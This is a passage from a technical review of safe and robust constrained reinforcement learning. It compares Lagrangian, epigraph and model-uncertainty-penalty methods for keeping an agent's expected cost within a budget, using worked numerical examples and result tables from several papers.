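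The predicted cost in the left-hand column is not a bound. The return-optimal model's predicted cost of 0.048 is within the budget of 0.1, but its upper bound of 0.245 exceeds the budget.

An agent can avoid the compromise by training two models for the same policy, one for each bound. It could instead train one model on R + λ(M − C), which gives a tight lower bound on return minus λ times cost. But the agent can't recover the cost from that bound. With λ = 8, crossing scores 8.4 − 1.6 = 6.8, and so does a perfectly safe route with a return of 6.8.

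A larger M makes the logarithm nearly linear over the range of possible costs, which tightens an exact model's bound from 0.259 at M = 2 to 0.209 at M = 10 and 0.201 at M = 100. However, it also magnifies the penalty for differing from the real dynamics. Over the same values of M, the return-optimal model's bound rises from 0.245 to 0.98 and then to 9.4, even though no crossing can cost more than 1.

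Long tasks make this worse. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the reward in MnM's discounted theorem is replaced with m − c(s,a), with m > 1. The maximum M becomes m/(1−γ), which is 200 for m = 2 and γ = 0.99. If a policy incurs no cost in the model and the KL divergence from q to p is 0.001 at each step, the penalties add up to 0.1. This lowers the bound on return by about 10%, but raises the bound on cost from 0 to 19. Budgets usually limit rare events and are small compared with the maximum, so certifying cost requires a much more accurate model than certifying return.

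Both bounds also rely on the same estimate of the log ratio, so one faulty classifier can make the policy look both better and safer than it is. For example, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every transition inflates the supposed lower bound on return to 10 and reduces the supposed upper bound on cost to 0.

### When the worst return and the worst cost need different models

An uncertainty set also gives both bounds if it contains the real dynamics. Its lowest return is then a lower bound on real return, and its highest cost is an upper bound on real cost. In the crossing example, one pessimistic model gives both bounds because a failed crossing lowers the return and adds the cost.

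An outcome that raises return can also raise cost. Suppose a delivery agent can take a shortcut, and the trip is either fast, with return 10 and cost 1, or slow, with return 2 and cost 0. From the data, the probability f of a fast trip could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected return is 2 + 8f, so the worst return is 4.4, at f = 0.3. The expected cost is f, so the worst cost is 0.7, at f = 0.7, and no single model gives both.

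A common way to handle a budget is to maximise return minus a multiplier λ times cost, and an adversarial model can attack that combination directly. For the shortcut it minimises

2 + (8 − λ)·f.

While λ is below 8, the adversary makes the trip slow, because losing 8 of return hurts the agent more than avoiding 1 of cost helps it. Above 8, the adversary switches to the fast end. At λ = 1 the combined value is 4.1, compared with 4.4 − 0.7 = 3.7 when the two worst cases are taken separately. In general,

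[minimum of J(π,q) − λ·C(π,q)] ≥ [minimum of J(π,q)] − λ·[maximum of C(π,q)],

and the two sides are equal only if one model is worst for both.

The figure of 3.7 doesn't correspond to any possible world, since f can't be both 0.3 and 0.7. It is too low as an estimate of the weighted sum. But the budget is a separate limit that must hold whatever f is, so 0.7 is the number to compare with it.

To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose there is also a long road that always returns 3 at no cost, and the budget is 0.5. A Lagrangian algorithm raises λ when the predicted cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when within budget. With λ = 1, the adversary presents a shortcut that costs 0.3, so λ falls to zero and the agent takes the shortcut every time. Starting from a high λ only delays this. The agent first takes the long road, which costs nothing, so λ falls until the agent prefers the shortcut.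 By then the adversary is presenting the slow version. If the real value of f is 0.6, the agent exceeds its budget on average.

With separate worst cases for return and cost, the agent takes the shortcut on at most 0.5/0.7, or 71%, of its trips. Its return is then guaranteed to be at least 4.0 and its cost at most 0.5.

The general problem is called a robust constrained Markov decision process:

choose π to maximise [the minimum of J(π,q) over q in U], subject to [the maximum of C(π,q) over q in U] ≤ budget.

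### One adversary for return and cost

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, combined robust and constrained decision processes in this form. Their uncertainty set surrounds the estimated dynamics at each state and action with a ball, whose radius depends on the number of recorded transitions, n:

√((2/n)·log(S·A·2^S/δ)),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The radius limits the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. With 10 states, 5 actions, 100 records for each pair and 90% confidence, it is 0.51, so an adversary can move about a quarter of the probability at every step. This is a cautious set even for a tiny problem.

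The derivation correctly starts with two models, one that is worst for return and one that is worst for cost. It then keeps only one, chosen by the designer, on the grounds that a real trajectory produces both return and cost together. This doesn't justify dropping the other model. Reality does follow a single model, but nobody knows which one, and the worst candidate for return need not be the worst for cost. In the shortcut example, prioritizing return gives a predicted cost of 0.3 when the true cost could be 0.7. If the designer prioritizes cost instead, the ceiling of 0.7 is valid, but the predicted return is 7.6 when only 4.4 is guaranteed. The second choice is clearly better if the budget matters more.

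The printed algorithm also has its signs reversed. The problem is to minimise a cost, but the algorithm picks the transition with the lowest expected cost and moves the policy up the gradient. In an inventory-management test, the non-robust agent had a slightly higher expected return than the robust ones. The published plot shows only returns, so we can't tell from it whether the robust agent kept to its budget.

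Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, objects that this method protects only return or only cost, trains the policy against the worst dynamics from the start, and can abruptly change the worst-case model everywhere after a small change in the value estimates. Bossens proposes two alternatives. "Robust Lagrangian" computes the model that minimises return minus λ times cost. "Adversarial" trains a neural network to minimise the same quantity gradually, starting from the estimated dynamics.

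The adversary's update resembles RAMBO's, except that the value it is trained to lower combines future return and future cost. A second multiplier limits the adversary's distance from the estimated dynamics. Bossens measures this distance on randomly chosen states and actions. If it were measured only on states the adversary generates, the adversary could satisfy the limit by steering towards states where the distance happens to be small. All states and actions share the multiplier, so the limit does not strictly hold for each state and action.

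He compared these methods on inventory management and on two small grid worlds where some cells incur a cost. He trained each method for 5,000 episodes in each of 20 runs, then tested it under altered dynamics. In navigation tests 1A and 2A, the agent's moves succeeded with varying probability. In 1B, the agent was displaced after some moves, and in 2B, half of its moves failed in the most harmful way. The score is the return minus 500 times any cost above the budget.

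| Test | Adversarial | Robust Lagrangian | Robust return | Robust cost | Constrained, not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3,059 | 32 | −3,843 | −7,812 | −3,977 |
| Navigation 1A | −77 | −191 | −4,826 | −200 | −134 |
| Navigation 1B | −72 | −274 | −4,751 | −735 | −124 |
| Navigation 2A | −48 | −317 | −276 | −31 | −259 |
| Navigation 2B | −1,437 | −1,451 | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,682 |

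The adversarial method came first in two of the five tests and second in the other three. The method that made only the cost robust came first in both tests of the second grid world, where the budget was tight. In the first grid world, that method kept the agent away from costly cells but didn't get it to the goal, and its score of exactly −200 over 200 steps suggests a loss of 1 point per step. At that rate, return can account for at most 100 of the 1,259 points that the best method lost in test 2B, which lasted 100 steps. The rest corresponds to an average cost about 2.3 above the budget, which was about 0.6 after adjusting for the test's lack of discounting. The harmful moves in that test may lie outside the uncertainty set, where no guarantee applies.

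*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops the same kind of game further. The policy and adversary both follow gradients of the Lagrangian, and the paper proves that sample-based training reaches an average regret of ε with roughly 1/ε³ samples. This rate describes how quickly the players solve their game. As the shortcut shows, it doesn't make one adversary's predicted cost an upper bound on real cost.

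### Separate worst cases and the duality gap

Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use separate worst-case models for return and cost. They point out that this complicates the problem, because return minus λ times cost is then not the value of any single decision process. With known dynamics, this difference is the return for a modified reward, r − λc, so any reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise it.

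Their algorithm computes the gradients of the worst-case return and the worst-case constraint value, adds λ times the second to the first, and moves the policy along the sum. It then raises λ if the policy violates the constraint in the worst case. If some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin ζ to spare, the best λ is at most 2/(ζ(1−γ)), which limits the range to search. Wang and colleagues prove that the method converges to a stationary point, where following the gradient brings no further improvement, and that the resulting policy is feasible, but not that it is the best feasible policy.

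They also criticise Russel and colleagues for ignoring that the worst-case model changes with the policy. This objection seems mistaken. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, use a version of Danskin's theorem. It states that if there is only one worst model, the gradient of the worst-case value is the ordinary policy gradient with that model held fixed. The change in the model therefore has no first-order effect on the worst-case value, just as ROMBRL's implicit term vanishes at the exact worst case. The real fault in the earlier method is that it evaluates one total under the model that is worst for the other.

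Separate worst cases also make Lagrangian methods harder to justify. In the original problem, we choose a policy and λ then penalizes any constraint violation. Lagrangian methods solve the dual problem instead, finding the best policy for each λ and then choosing the λ that gives the lowest value. The two problems have the same answer, a property called strong duality, when the dynamics are known and some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The proof requires the possible patterns of visits to states and actions to form a convex set, so that any mixture of two patterns is also the pattern of some policy. Wang and colleagues show that convexity can fail when each policy has its own worst-case model.

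*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which return and cost have different worst-case models. In effect, a guard earns a reward of 1 for each step at base but must also spend enough time on patrol. Each attempt to leave on patrol succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the guard returns to base after one step away. The discount factor is 0.5. The worst case for time at base is a success probability of 0.75, while the worst case for time on patrol is 0.25.

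The paper's numerical illustration requires a discounted patrol time of 1, but no policy in the example can guarantee more than 2/9. With an achievable requirement of 1/9, the best policy tries to leave 47% of the time when at base and guarantees a return of 1.70. The dual value is higher, at 1.727. The guard can reach it by tossing a coin once at the start and then either never leaving or always trying to leave, but a policy of the usual kind, which chooses afresh at each step, can't. The gap is small here, but it shows that a Lagrangian algorithm may aim for a value that no policy of the kind it trains can achieve.

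Ma and colleagues therefore drop the multiplier. Their method, RRPO, checks the worst-case values at each step. If a constraint fails by more than a tolerance, RRPO updates the policy to reduce that violation. If all constraints hold but return has fallen well below the best recorded so far, it updates the policy to increase return. Otherwise it saves the policy and raises the target.

In a grid world with a longer, safe path and a short one that is dangerous when the floor is slippery, RRPO learned the safe path. A method that ignored model uncertainty learned the short one. The theorem's bounds on lost return and constraint violation both include a term proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest total variation distance between any two of its models. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the model is most uncertain, and more training does not remove this term. An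 earlier version of the proof had left it out.

### Conflicting gradients and the epigraph form

Following the gradient of the Lagrangian can fail even with the right multiplier. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem with two possible models, one worst for the main objective and the other worst for the constraint. At a poor starting policy, switching to better actions improves the objective in the first model but worsens the constraint in the second. The two gradients cancel, so the policy stays where it is.

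In a slightly altered version, the poor policy is strictly better than every policy close to it, but a distant policy is much better. The shortfall in the Lagrangian is at least 3γ/(16(1−γ)). For γ = 0.99, this lower bound is about 18.6, on a scale where total cost can reach 100. For a suitable budget, this happens at the multiplier λ that solves the dual problem, so tuning λ doesn't help.

Their remedy is the epigraph form, a standard device in constrained optimisation. It turns the objective into another constraint by asking whether any policy can reach a target return while staying within the budget:

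1. Set a target return.
2. Measure how far the current policy is from meeting the target and how far it exceeds the budget, each in its own worst case.
3. Update the policy on whichever shortfall is larger, and repeat until the larger one stops shrinking.
4. Raise the target if the policy now meets both requirements, lower it if not, and start again.

With the shortcut, the long road and a budget of 0.5, a target of 3.5 is achievable and a target of 4.4 is not. Repeatedly halving the interval between them leads to the correct answer, 4.0. Each update uses one gradient instead of a sum of gradients, so return and cost can't cancel each other in the same way.

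Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with five constraints. It quickly found policies that met the constraints and had low cost in all three settings: a set of five models, a KL ball around one model, and a single known model. The Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy with the KL ball, and a version that averaged past policies failed with the five models.

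The paper also claimed to prove that the epigraph method always finds a near-optimal policy. It now opens with an erratum stating that the proof contains an error and that its main result is incorrect. The proof treated the minimum over a set of gradients as equal to the minimum over all their mixtures. For the numbers −1 and 1, the smallest absolute value is 1, but mixing them equally gives 0. At a point where several models are equally bad, a mixture of their gradients can likewise be zero even when none of the gradients is.

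Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues show that this can trap a policy even without a budget. Their example has two ordinary states (1 and 2), a third state that costs 1 per visit, two actions and two models. In the first model, action B leads from state 1 to the costly state and then to state 2, where B keeps the agent safely in place. Action A leads to state 1 from either ordinary state. The second model is the same with states 1 and 2 swapped. The agent starts in each ordinary state with probability 0.45 and in the costly state with probability 0.1, and γ is 0.9.

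An agent that always chooses A incurs a cost only if it starts in the costly state, so its worst-case cost is 0.1. An agent that always chooses B may also have to pass through the costly state once, so its worst-case cost is 0.505. Switching to A in state 1 alone raises the total cost to about 3.2 in the second model, where A leads from state 1 to state 2, B leads from there to the costly state, and the agent then returns to state 1 and repeats the loop. Small changes in both states at once also raise the worst-case cost. Gradient steps from "always B" therefore stay close to it and never reach "always A", which is much better.

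### How hard is the robust problem?

Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty in general. Worst-case problems are normally tractable when the set of models is rectangular, meaning that an adversary can choose the transition for each state and action independently. But Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that with several constraints, finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even for rectangular sets. Deciding whether any policy satisfies all the constraints is also NP-hard. No algorithm can solve either problem in polynomial time unless P = NP.

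The feasibility result depends on there being more than one constraint. With a single cost and a rectangular uncertainty set, dynamic programming can find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, and a feasible policy exists exactly when that cost is within the budget.

They also identify two conditions under which gradient methods succeed, provided that the agent can start in any state. Either each policy has a unique worst-case model, or one worst-case model gives every action at least as high a cost as any other worst-case model does. Penalizing the adversary for its distance from a reference model can make the worst case unique, as a KL penalty does when the adversary chooses independently for each state and action. But the worst-case model for return can still differ from the one for cost, even when each is unique. When the return target and the cost budget are equally far from being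 met, an epigraph method has to account for both models, and their gradients can conflict.

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated search over targets. Its objective is a cost rather than a return, and it minimises the larger of two numbers, the worst-case objective divided by a large constant and the worst-case violation of the budget. If the objective can't exceed 100 and the constant is 200, the first number is at most 0.5, so any violation above 0.5 takes priority. Once the policy meets its constraints, the method minimises the objective. On four small problems, it was about two to six times as fast as the epigraph method. In a navigation task on a frozen lake, it took 160 seconds, while the epigraph method took 454 to 620, depending on the discount factor.

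Ganguly and colleagues also state that their method finds a feasible policy within ε of the best after about 1/ε² updates, given a known safety margin. That guarantee appears to conflict with the hardness result, since both cover rectangular sets and several constraints. Both could be true if the constants hidden in the 1/ε² rate grow exponentially with problem size, or if the assumed margin excludes the hard cases. The later paper doesn't discuss the guarantee, so for now the speed measurements are better evidence for the method than the theorem.

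*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) compares its policies with a stricter benchmark, a policy that may use memory but must meet its threshold along every trajectory an adversary can produce, not just on average. With a budget of 0.5, this policy can never take the shortcut, because a single fast trip has a cost of 1.

Checking a finished policy is much easier than finding the best one. For a rectangular set of models, dynamic programming can compute the policy's lowest return and highest cost in separate calculations, each of which produces its own worst-case model. An agent can therefore search for a policy with any method, even one without a guarantee, and reject the result if its worst-case cost exceeds the budget.

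## How can a constraint be enforced with learned-model bounds?

Checking the finished policy against its budget is enough if the agent trains entirely in a model and is deployed once. An agent that keeps collecting real data runs a new policy in every round, and each one needs its own upper bound on real expected cost that does not exceed the budget. The bound has to apply to the policy that actually runs, including any random exploration or switching between policies that the designer adds after calculating it.

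### A price on cost is not a limit

A high lower bound on return gives no information about cost. The shortcut in the previous section earns its high return on exactly the trips that incur the cost. Including cost in the reward helps only slightly. Let L be a lower bound on the combined value, which is return minus λ times cost, and let J_max be the highest possible return. The real cost is at most (J_max − L)/λ. For the crossing with λ = 8, J_max is 10 and the exact combined value is 6.8. Using that exact value as L gives a cost bound of 0.4, twice the true cost. With λ = 100, the bound falls to 0.216.

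Training with a fixed λ doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the budget either, because λ only sets how much extra return justifies each unit of cost. Suppose a crossing fails with probability f, so that its return is 10 − 8f and its cost is f. With λ = 12 and a zero-cost detour that returns 8, the agent crosses only if f is below 0.1, which happens to match the budget of 0.1. If the detour returns 5 instead, the same agent crosses whenever f is below 0.25, so its cost can exceed the budget.

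Lagrangian methods adjust the weight on cost, called the multiplier, during training, but the adjustment lags behind the policy. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) describe in *CSPO* how the multiplier is still small when violations begin and still large after they end, so cost oscillates around the budget. While the policy is over budget, their model-free method temporarily raises the multiplier by α·g/‖∇g‖², where g is the excess cost and ∇g is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. With α = 1, this increase adds the smallest parameter change that would remove the violation if cost were linear in the parameters. The correction speeds up recovery but starts only after the policy has exceeded its budget.

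### Average cost and single episodes

"Zero violation" can mean several things. Some analyses add up expected cost minus budget over all episodes, so an episode under budget can offset one over budget. Others add up only the amounts over budget. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) requires the policy in every episode to have an expected cost within the budget.

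Even this standard limits only an average. An agent that crosses half the time and fails in 20% of its crossings has an expected failure rate of 0.1 per episode. It therefore meets the budget of 0.1 in every one of 1,000 episodes, although about 100 of them contain a failure.

Limiting expected cost also limits how often high-cost episodes occur. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an episode's cost reaches k is at most the expected cost divided by k. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, a common budget for expected cost is 25 per episode. A policy that just meets it could have a cost of 50 in half its episodes and zero in the rest. The budget would have to be 1.25 for this inequality alone to ensure that 95% of episodes stay below 25.

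### The constrained joint problem

A joint objective with a budget can be written as follows:

choose π, q_r and q_c to maximise L(π,q_r), subject to U(π,q_c) ≤ budget.

L is a lower bound on return, U is an upper bound on cost, and q_r and q_c are the models used to compute them. If both bounds hold for every model, the agent may choose the models that make them tightest. With an uncertainty set, it must instead use the lowest return and the highest cost in the set, which may come from different models.

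With the variational bounds from the previous section, sharing one model between the return and cost bounds can lower the guaranteed return. With a budget of 0.22, separate models allow the crossing and guarantee a return of 8.40. A single model with a failure probability of 0.067 also meets the budget, and guarantees 8.37. With a budget of 0.20, the single model has to be the one that makes the cost bound tight, and the guaranteed return drops to 8.13.

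If the cost bound is loose, the constraint may rule out every policy, including safe ones. This is more serious than the effect of a loose return bound, which may only lead the agent to a worse policy. With costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the additive bound adds 9,900 times the model's average total variation error to the predicted cost. If that error is 0.001, even a policy with a predicted cost of zero has an upper bound of 9.9.

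### Adding model uncertainty to the cost

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the additive bound into a penalty that the agent can compute inside the model. Their method is called CAP. It uses a version of the telescoping lemma that averages over the policy's simulated visits, so it needs no real data from the new policy. Real cost is at most the discounted sum, in the model, of

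c(s,a) + γβ·u(s,a),

where β is the largest possible future cost and u(s,a) is an upper limit on the model's total variation error at that state and action. A policy that stays within budget under this inflated cost also does so in reality. For finite problems with S states, A actions and n records of a state–action pair, the theorem uses

u = √((S/8n)·log(4SA/δ)),

and the guarantee then holds for all policies at once with probability 1 − δ. Replacing 4SA with 4KSA extends it to all K rounds of training.

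The theorem's penalty is usually far too large to use. With 10 states, 5 actions, 100 records per state-action pair and 90% confidence, u is 0.31. At γ = 0.99, the penalties add up to about 3,050, although no policy can have a real cost above 100. Certifying a perfectly safe policy for a budget of 1 would take about 930 million records per pair at γ = 0.99 and about 77,000 at γ = 0.9.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the constrained problem may have no solution, so in practice CAP uses κ/√n for finite problems and a neural-network estimate of uncertainty, multiplied by κ, for larger ones. After each round it updates

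κ_new = max(0, κ + α·(measured cost − budget)).

The penalty κ grows when the last policy exceeded the cost budget and shrinks when it stayed under. This rule does not guarantee safety, because κ rises only after a violation and can fall too far while the agent is safe.

The adaptive version still worked well on small problems. In 100 random 8×8 grid worlds, it never exceeded the budget in 30 rounds of training and came close to the best possible return. Fixed values of κ led to violations in some grids and needless caution in others. This result supports the adaptive rule more than the theorem, because the adaptive version did not use the theorem's penalty.

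The larger tests used a running robot with a speed limit and an image-based car-racing game in which the car must never skid. Every episode had 1,000 steps.

| Task and budget | Method | Real steps | Final return | Final cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 152 | CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 of 100 |
| Running, 152 | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 150.7 | 108 of 1,000 |
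| Running, 152 | FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 160.2 | 203 of 1,000 |
| Racing, 0 | CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 of 200 |
| Racing, 0 | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 of 1,000 |
| Racing, 0 | FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 of 1,000 |

CAP needed much less data than the model-free methods PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS to reach a similar return, and it exceeded the cost limit far less often on the running task. In the racing game, CAP skidded in nearly half of its episodes, and its final average cost was still slightly above the limit. PPO-Lagrangian stopped skidding, but its negative return shows that it had not learned to race.

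### Optimism for reward and pessimism for cost

A cautious agent learns slowly, because it avoids the places where its model is uncertain. DOPE+, the method of Yu and colleagues, addresses this by adding uncertainty to the reward as well as to the cost. It applies to finite problems with episodes of H steps, where the dynamics, rewards and costs are unknown.

After each episode, DOPE+ builds an uncertainty set from the observed frequency of every transition. It then inflates the estimated cost of each action by two allowances, R for noise in the cost measurements and U for error in the dynamics. The main theorem shows that, with high probability, the inflated cost of any policy under any model in the set is at least its real cost. The algorithm can therefore choose the policy and the model together:

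choose π and q to maximise the optimistic return, subject to inflated cost ≤ budget.

The optimistic return adds multiples of R and U to the estimated reward. The multiples are proportional to H divided by the safety margin, which is the budget minus the expected cost of a known safe policy. A small margin limits how much the agent can explore, so it needs a larger incentive to do so.

Choosing π and q becomes a linear program if the variables are the probabilities of being in state s at a given step, taking action a and moving to s'. These probabilities determine the policy and the model, and the objective and the constraint are linear in them.

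The inflated constraint can rule out every policy at first, so DOPE+ begins by running the known safe policy. The number of episodes this takes grows as H³S²A divided by the square of the margin. Afterwards, the total return lost relative to the best safe policy grows only as the square root of the number of episodes. An earlier method, DOPE, treated the remaining cost as if it could vary by its full range at each step, which bounds the sum of the variances along an episode by H³. DOPE+ bounds this sum by 2H², which reduces the main part of U, and the lost return, by a factor of about √H.

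Yu and colleagues tested both methods on a problem with three states and 30 steps per episode. Over 200,000 episodes, neither exceeded the budget, and DOPE+ lost less return. However, the test can't have used the theorem's constants. One term in U contains 10,000·H²·S², which makes the allowance more than 100,000 per step even if every episode visits the same state and action. No policy could meet a budget below 30 with that allowance, so the algorithm would keep running its safe starting policy. The test presumably used smaller constants, in which case the guarantee doesn't explain why neither method exceeded the budget.

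DOPE+ comes close to the constrained joint problem. It chooses a policy and a model together under a valid upper bound on cost, but it maximises an upper estimate of return rather than a lower bound. Subtracting R and U from the estimated reward would give a lower bound, because the same theorem limits the model's error in both directions. The problem would still be a linear program, and its solution would have a guaranteed minimum return and maximum cost. But the agent would lose its incentive to explore, so the proof that it approaches the best safe policy would no longer apply. This variant follows from the theorem, but Yu and colleagues do not propose or test it.

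### A safe policy to fall back on

DOPE+ uses its safe policy only at the start. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), keeps a safe fallback policy available throughout each episode. It is designed for robots with continuous states. The fallback policy can come from a simulator or recorded data, and it may perform poorly as long as it is safe.

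Like CAP, SOOPER adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost. It does this only to predict the cost of the fallback policy, which is easier to assess than a policy that is still learning. Before each action a, it checks whether

(cost so far) + γᵗ·Q_c(s,a) < budget,

where Q_c(s,a) is the inflated cost of taking a once and then following the fallback policy. If the test fails, the fallback policy takes over.

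The learning policy trains in simulated episodes that end whenever the test would fail. At that point it receives a pessimistic estimate of the fallback policy's subsequent return. Training therefore favours safe behaviour that achieves a higher return than the fallback. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under the real dynamics, the return calculated this way is a lower bound on the combined policy's real return. The practical objective uses the learned model and adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it is no longer a lower bound.

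The safety theorem states that every episode's policy stays within budget with high probability. It assumes Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics, a model with correct error estimates, and a fallback policy that is safe under every model in the initial set. The proof also requires the fallback policy to stay in control until the episode ends, but the rule as printed repeats the test at every step.

The test has a more serious gap when outcomes are random. Suppose an episode offers ten crossings in a row, each with a 0.09 chance of a failure that costs 1. The model is exact, the fallback policy always takes the detour, the budget is 0.1, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Before the first crossing, the predicted cost is 0.09, so the test allows it. If the crossing succeeds, the cost so far is still zero, so the test allows the next one. The chance of a failure somewhere in the episode is 1 −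 0.91¹⁰, or 0.61, so the expected cost is about six times the budget.

The agent falls back only after an action's bad outcomes, and after the good ones it has the whole budget available again. The proof instead averages over all outcomes as if the agent always fell back afterwards, so the theorem seems to be false as stated for random dynamics. A corrected test could subtract 0.09 from the budget each time the agent takes a crossing, whether or not the crossing fails, and would then allow only one crossing.

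This gap matters less when the dynamics are nearly deterministic, and SOOPER has performed well in experiments. Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies under altered dynamics for five simulated tasks, then continued training under the true dynamics. SOOPER was the only one of four methods to stay within budget throughout training on all five. It also stayed within budget when it started from two million recorded transitions of a navigation task, and when it controlled a cart and pole from images. On a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around tyres, it roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward over five runs while staying within budget.

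### Checking cost on several sampled models

A method can also estimate cost under several plausible models and use the highest estimate for the constraint. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) does this with LAMBDA, which draws several sets of model parameters from an approximate posterior, a distribution over the parameters that are plausible given the data. LAMBDA simulates the policy in each sampled model, then uses the highest estimated return as its objective and the highest estimated cost for its constraint. The two estimates can come from different models. A Lagrangian method with an additional quadratic penalty trains the policy on them.

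The highest cost among a few sampled models is not an upper bound on the real cost. If the real dynamics were one more draw from the posterior, a fixed policy's real cost would exceed all five sampled costs one time in six. Training makes this more likely, because it favours policies with low cost in the particular samples drawn.

LAMBDA has no formal guarantee, but on six Safety Gym tasks in which the robot sees only images from its own camera, it was the only method tested that met the cost budget on every task at the end of training. It used one or two million steps, while the model-free baselines had 10 million on most tasks and 100 million on the hardest. It did not learn one of the tasks, pushing a box to a goal. Its average cost during training was similar to the baselines', so it was not consistently safe while learning. Averaging the sampled models instead of taking the highest estimates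 made the agent both less safe and less successful.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves a guarantee for this approach. Its method, SBSRL, maximises return in the average model while requiring the policy to meet a slightly reduced budget in each of M sampled models. If at least one sampled model is within a distance ζ of the real dynamics everywhere, the reduction covers the remaining error. Under that condition, every policy that meets the reduced budget in all M models also meets the original budget in the real system, in every episode.

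The difficulty is the number of samples. For confidence 1 − δ and a state with d dimensions, the theorem requires

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d·(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where B limits how far the real dynamics can be from the initial model, and φ(ζ) measures how unlikely a random sample is to come within ζ of a given function. With B = 1, φ = 1 and 95% confidence, three dimensions need about 270 samples, while 45 dimensions need about 6 × 10²⁹. A smaller ζ makes φ larger. SBSRL also needs at least one policy that is safe under every initially plausible model, for the same reason that DOPE+ and SOOPER need a known safe policy.

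SBSRL explores through a second constraint, which requires the policy to visit enough uncertain states. The constraint has no effect if the policy with the highest return already does this. Once no safe policy can satisfy the constraint, there is little left to learn and training stops. The final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach through a continuous path of safe policies, though a better one may exist beyond an unsafe region.

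SBSRL stayed within budget in every round while learning to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget on both tasks. On a real car, SBSRL used an ensemble of neural networks and an observation with 45 numbers. This setup is far outside the range where the theorem is practical. Over three runs, SBSRL improved on its starting policy and stayed safe, while a version that used the ensemble's average cost estimate had higher costs.

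### Safe planning with a world model

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, a method that builds on TD-MPC2 and has no formal bound. SPOWL adds predictions of cost and long-run cost to the latent-space model, so the policy affects the model's loss through the cost values as well as the reward values.

At each step, SPOWL compares an action from a short plan with the action its policy would take. It uses the planned action only if the estimated return is at least as high and the estimated cost is no higher. The planner compares candidate plans with the average return and cost of the policy's own simulated trajectories. This avoids a problem with fixed limits on long-run cost. When the limit was low, early cost estimates were so high that the planner learned almost nothing, but raising it made violations increase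 rapidly. However, if the policy is dangerous, a plan that is only slightly less dangerous can still pass SPOWL's test. SPOWL uses the cost budget only when training the policy, with a Lagrangian method.

The cost estimates are also averages over an ensemble. Using the highest estimate as the training target made the agent overestimate cost and perform worse, while using the lowest led to dangerous violations. The table shows return and cost per episode after five million steps for SPOWL, SafeDreamer (a safe world-model agent), and TD-MPC2, which ignores cost.

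| Task | SPOWL: return, cost | SafeDreamer: return, cost | TD-MPC2: return, cost | SPOWL's cost per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier goal | 26.9, 1.5 | 12.0, 10.3 | 27.5, 52.3 | 13.3 |
| Point robot, harder goal | 13.7, 4.8 | 5.2, 0 | 27.4, 179.0 | 28.0 |
| Point robot, pushing a box | 18.7, 1.8 | 12.5, 7.3 | 20.8, 34.2 | 10.3 |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | 10.0, 5.4 | 0.1, 0.3 | 33.4, 103.3 | 26.9 |
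| Car, goal | 31.3, 1.0 | 6.6, 0 | 34.8, 51.2 | 11.3 |
| Dog-like robot, goal | 19.0, 0.3 | 1.1, 0 | 27.9, 72.6 | 28.6 |
| Ant-like robot, goal | 38.9, 2.0 | 0.2, 0 | 61.0, 70.9 | 27.5 |

SPOWL removes most of TD-MPC2's cost, and on three of the seven tasks it keeps about 90% or more of the return. On the harder goal and button tasks, it loses at least half the return. SafeDreamer often has a lower cost, but mainly where it has barely learned the task. On the ant task, SafeDreamer could not collect data properly because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and many ended sooner.

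SPOWL's cost during training was 17% to 43% of TD-MPC2's, depending on the task. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur early in training. SPOWL starts without a known safe policy, so it has to learn what is dangerous partly by incurring cost.

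## How do joint objectives perform against likelihood-trained baselines?

Isolating the effect of a joint objective requires comparing two agents that differ only in the loss that trains the dynamics model. Few published comparisons come close, because most also change the network architecture, the number of models or the policy's objective, and any of these can change the return by itself. In the cleanest comparison, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) tested MnM-approx against MBPO.

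### Changing only the model's loss

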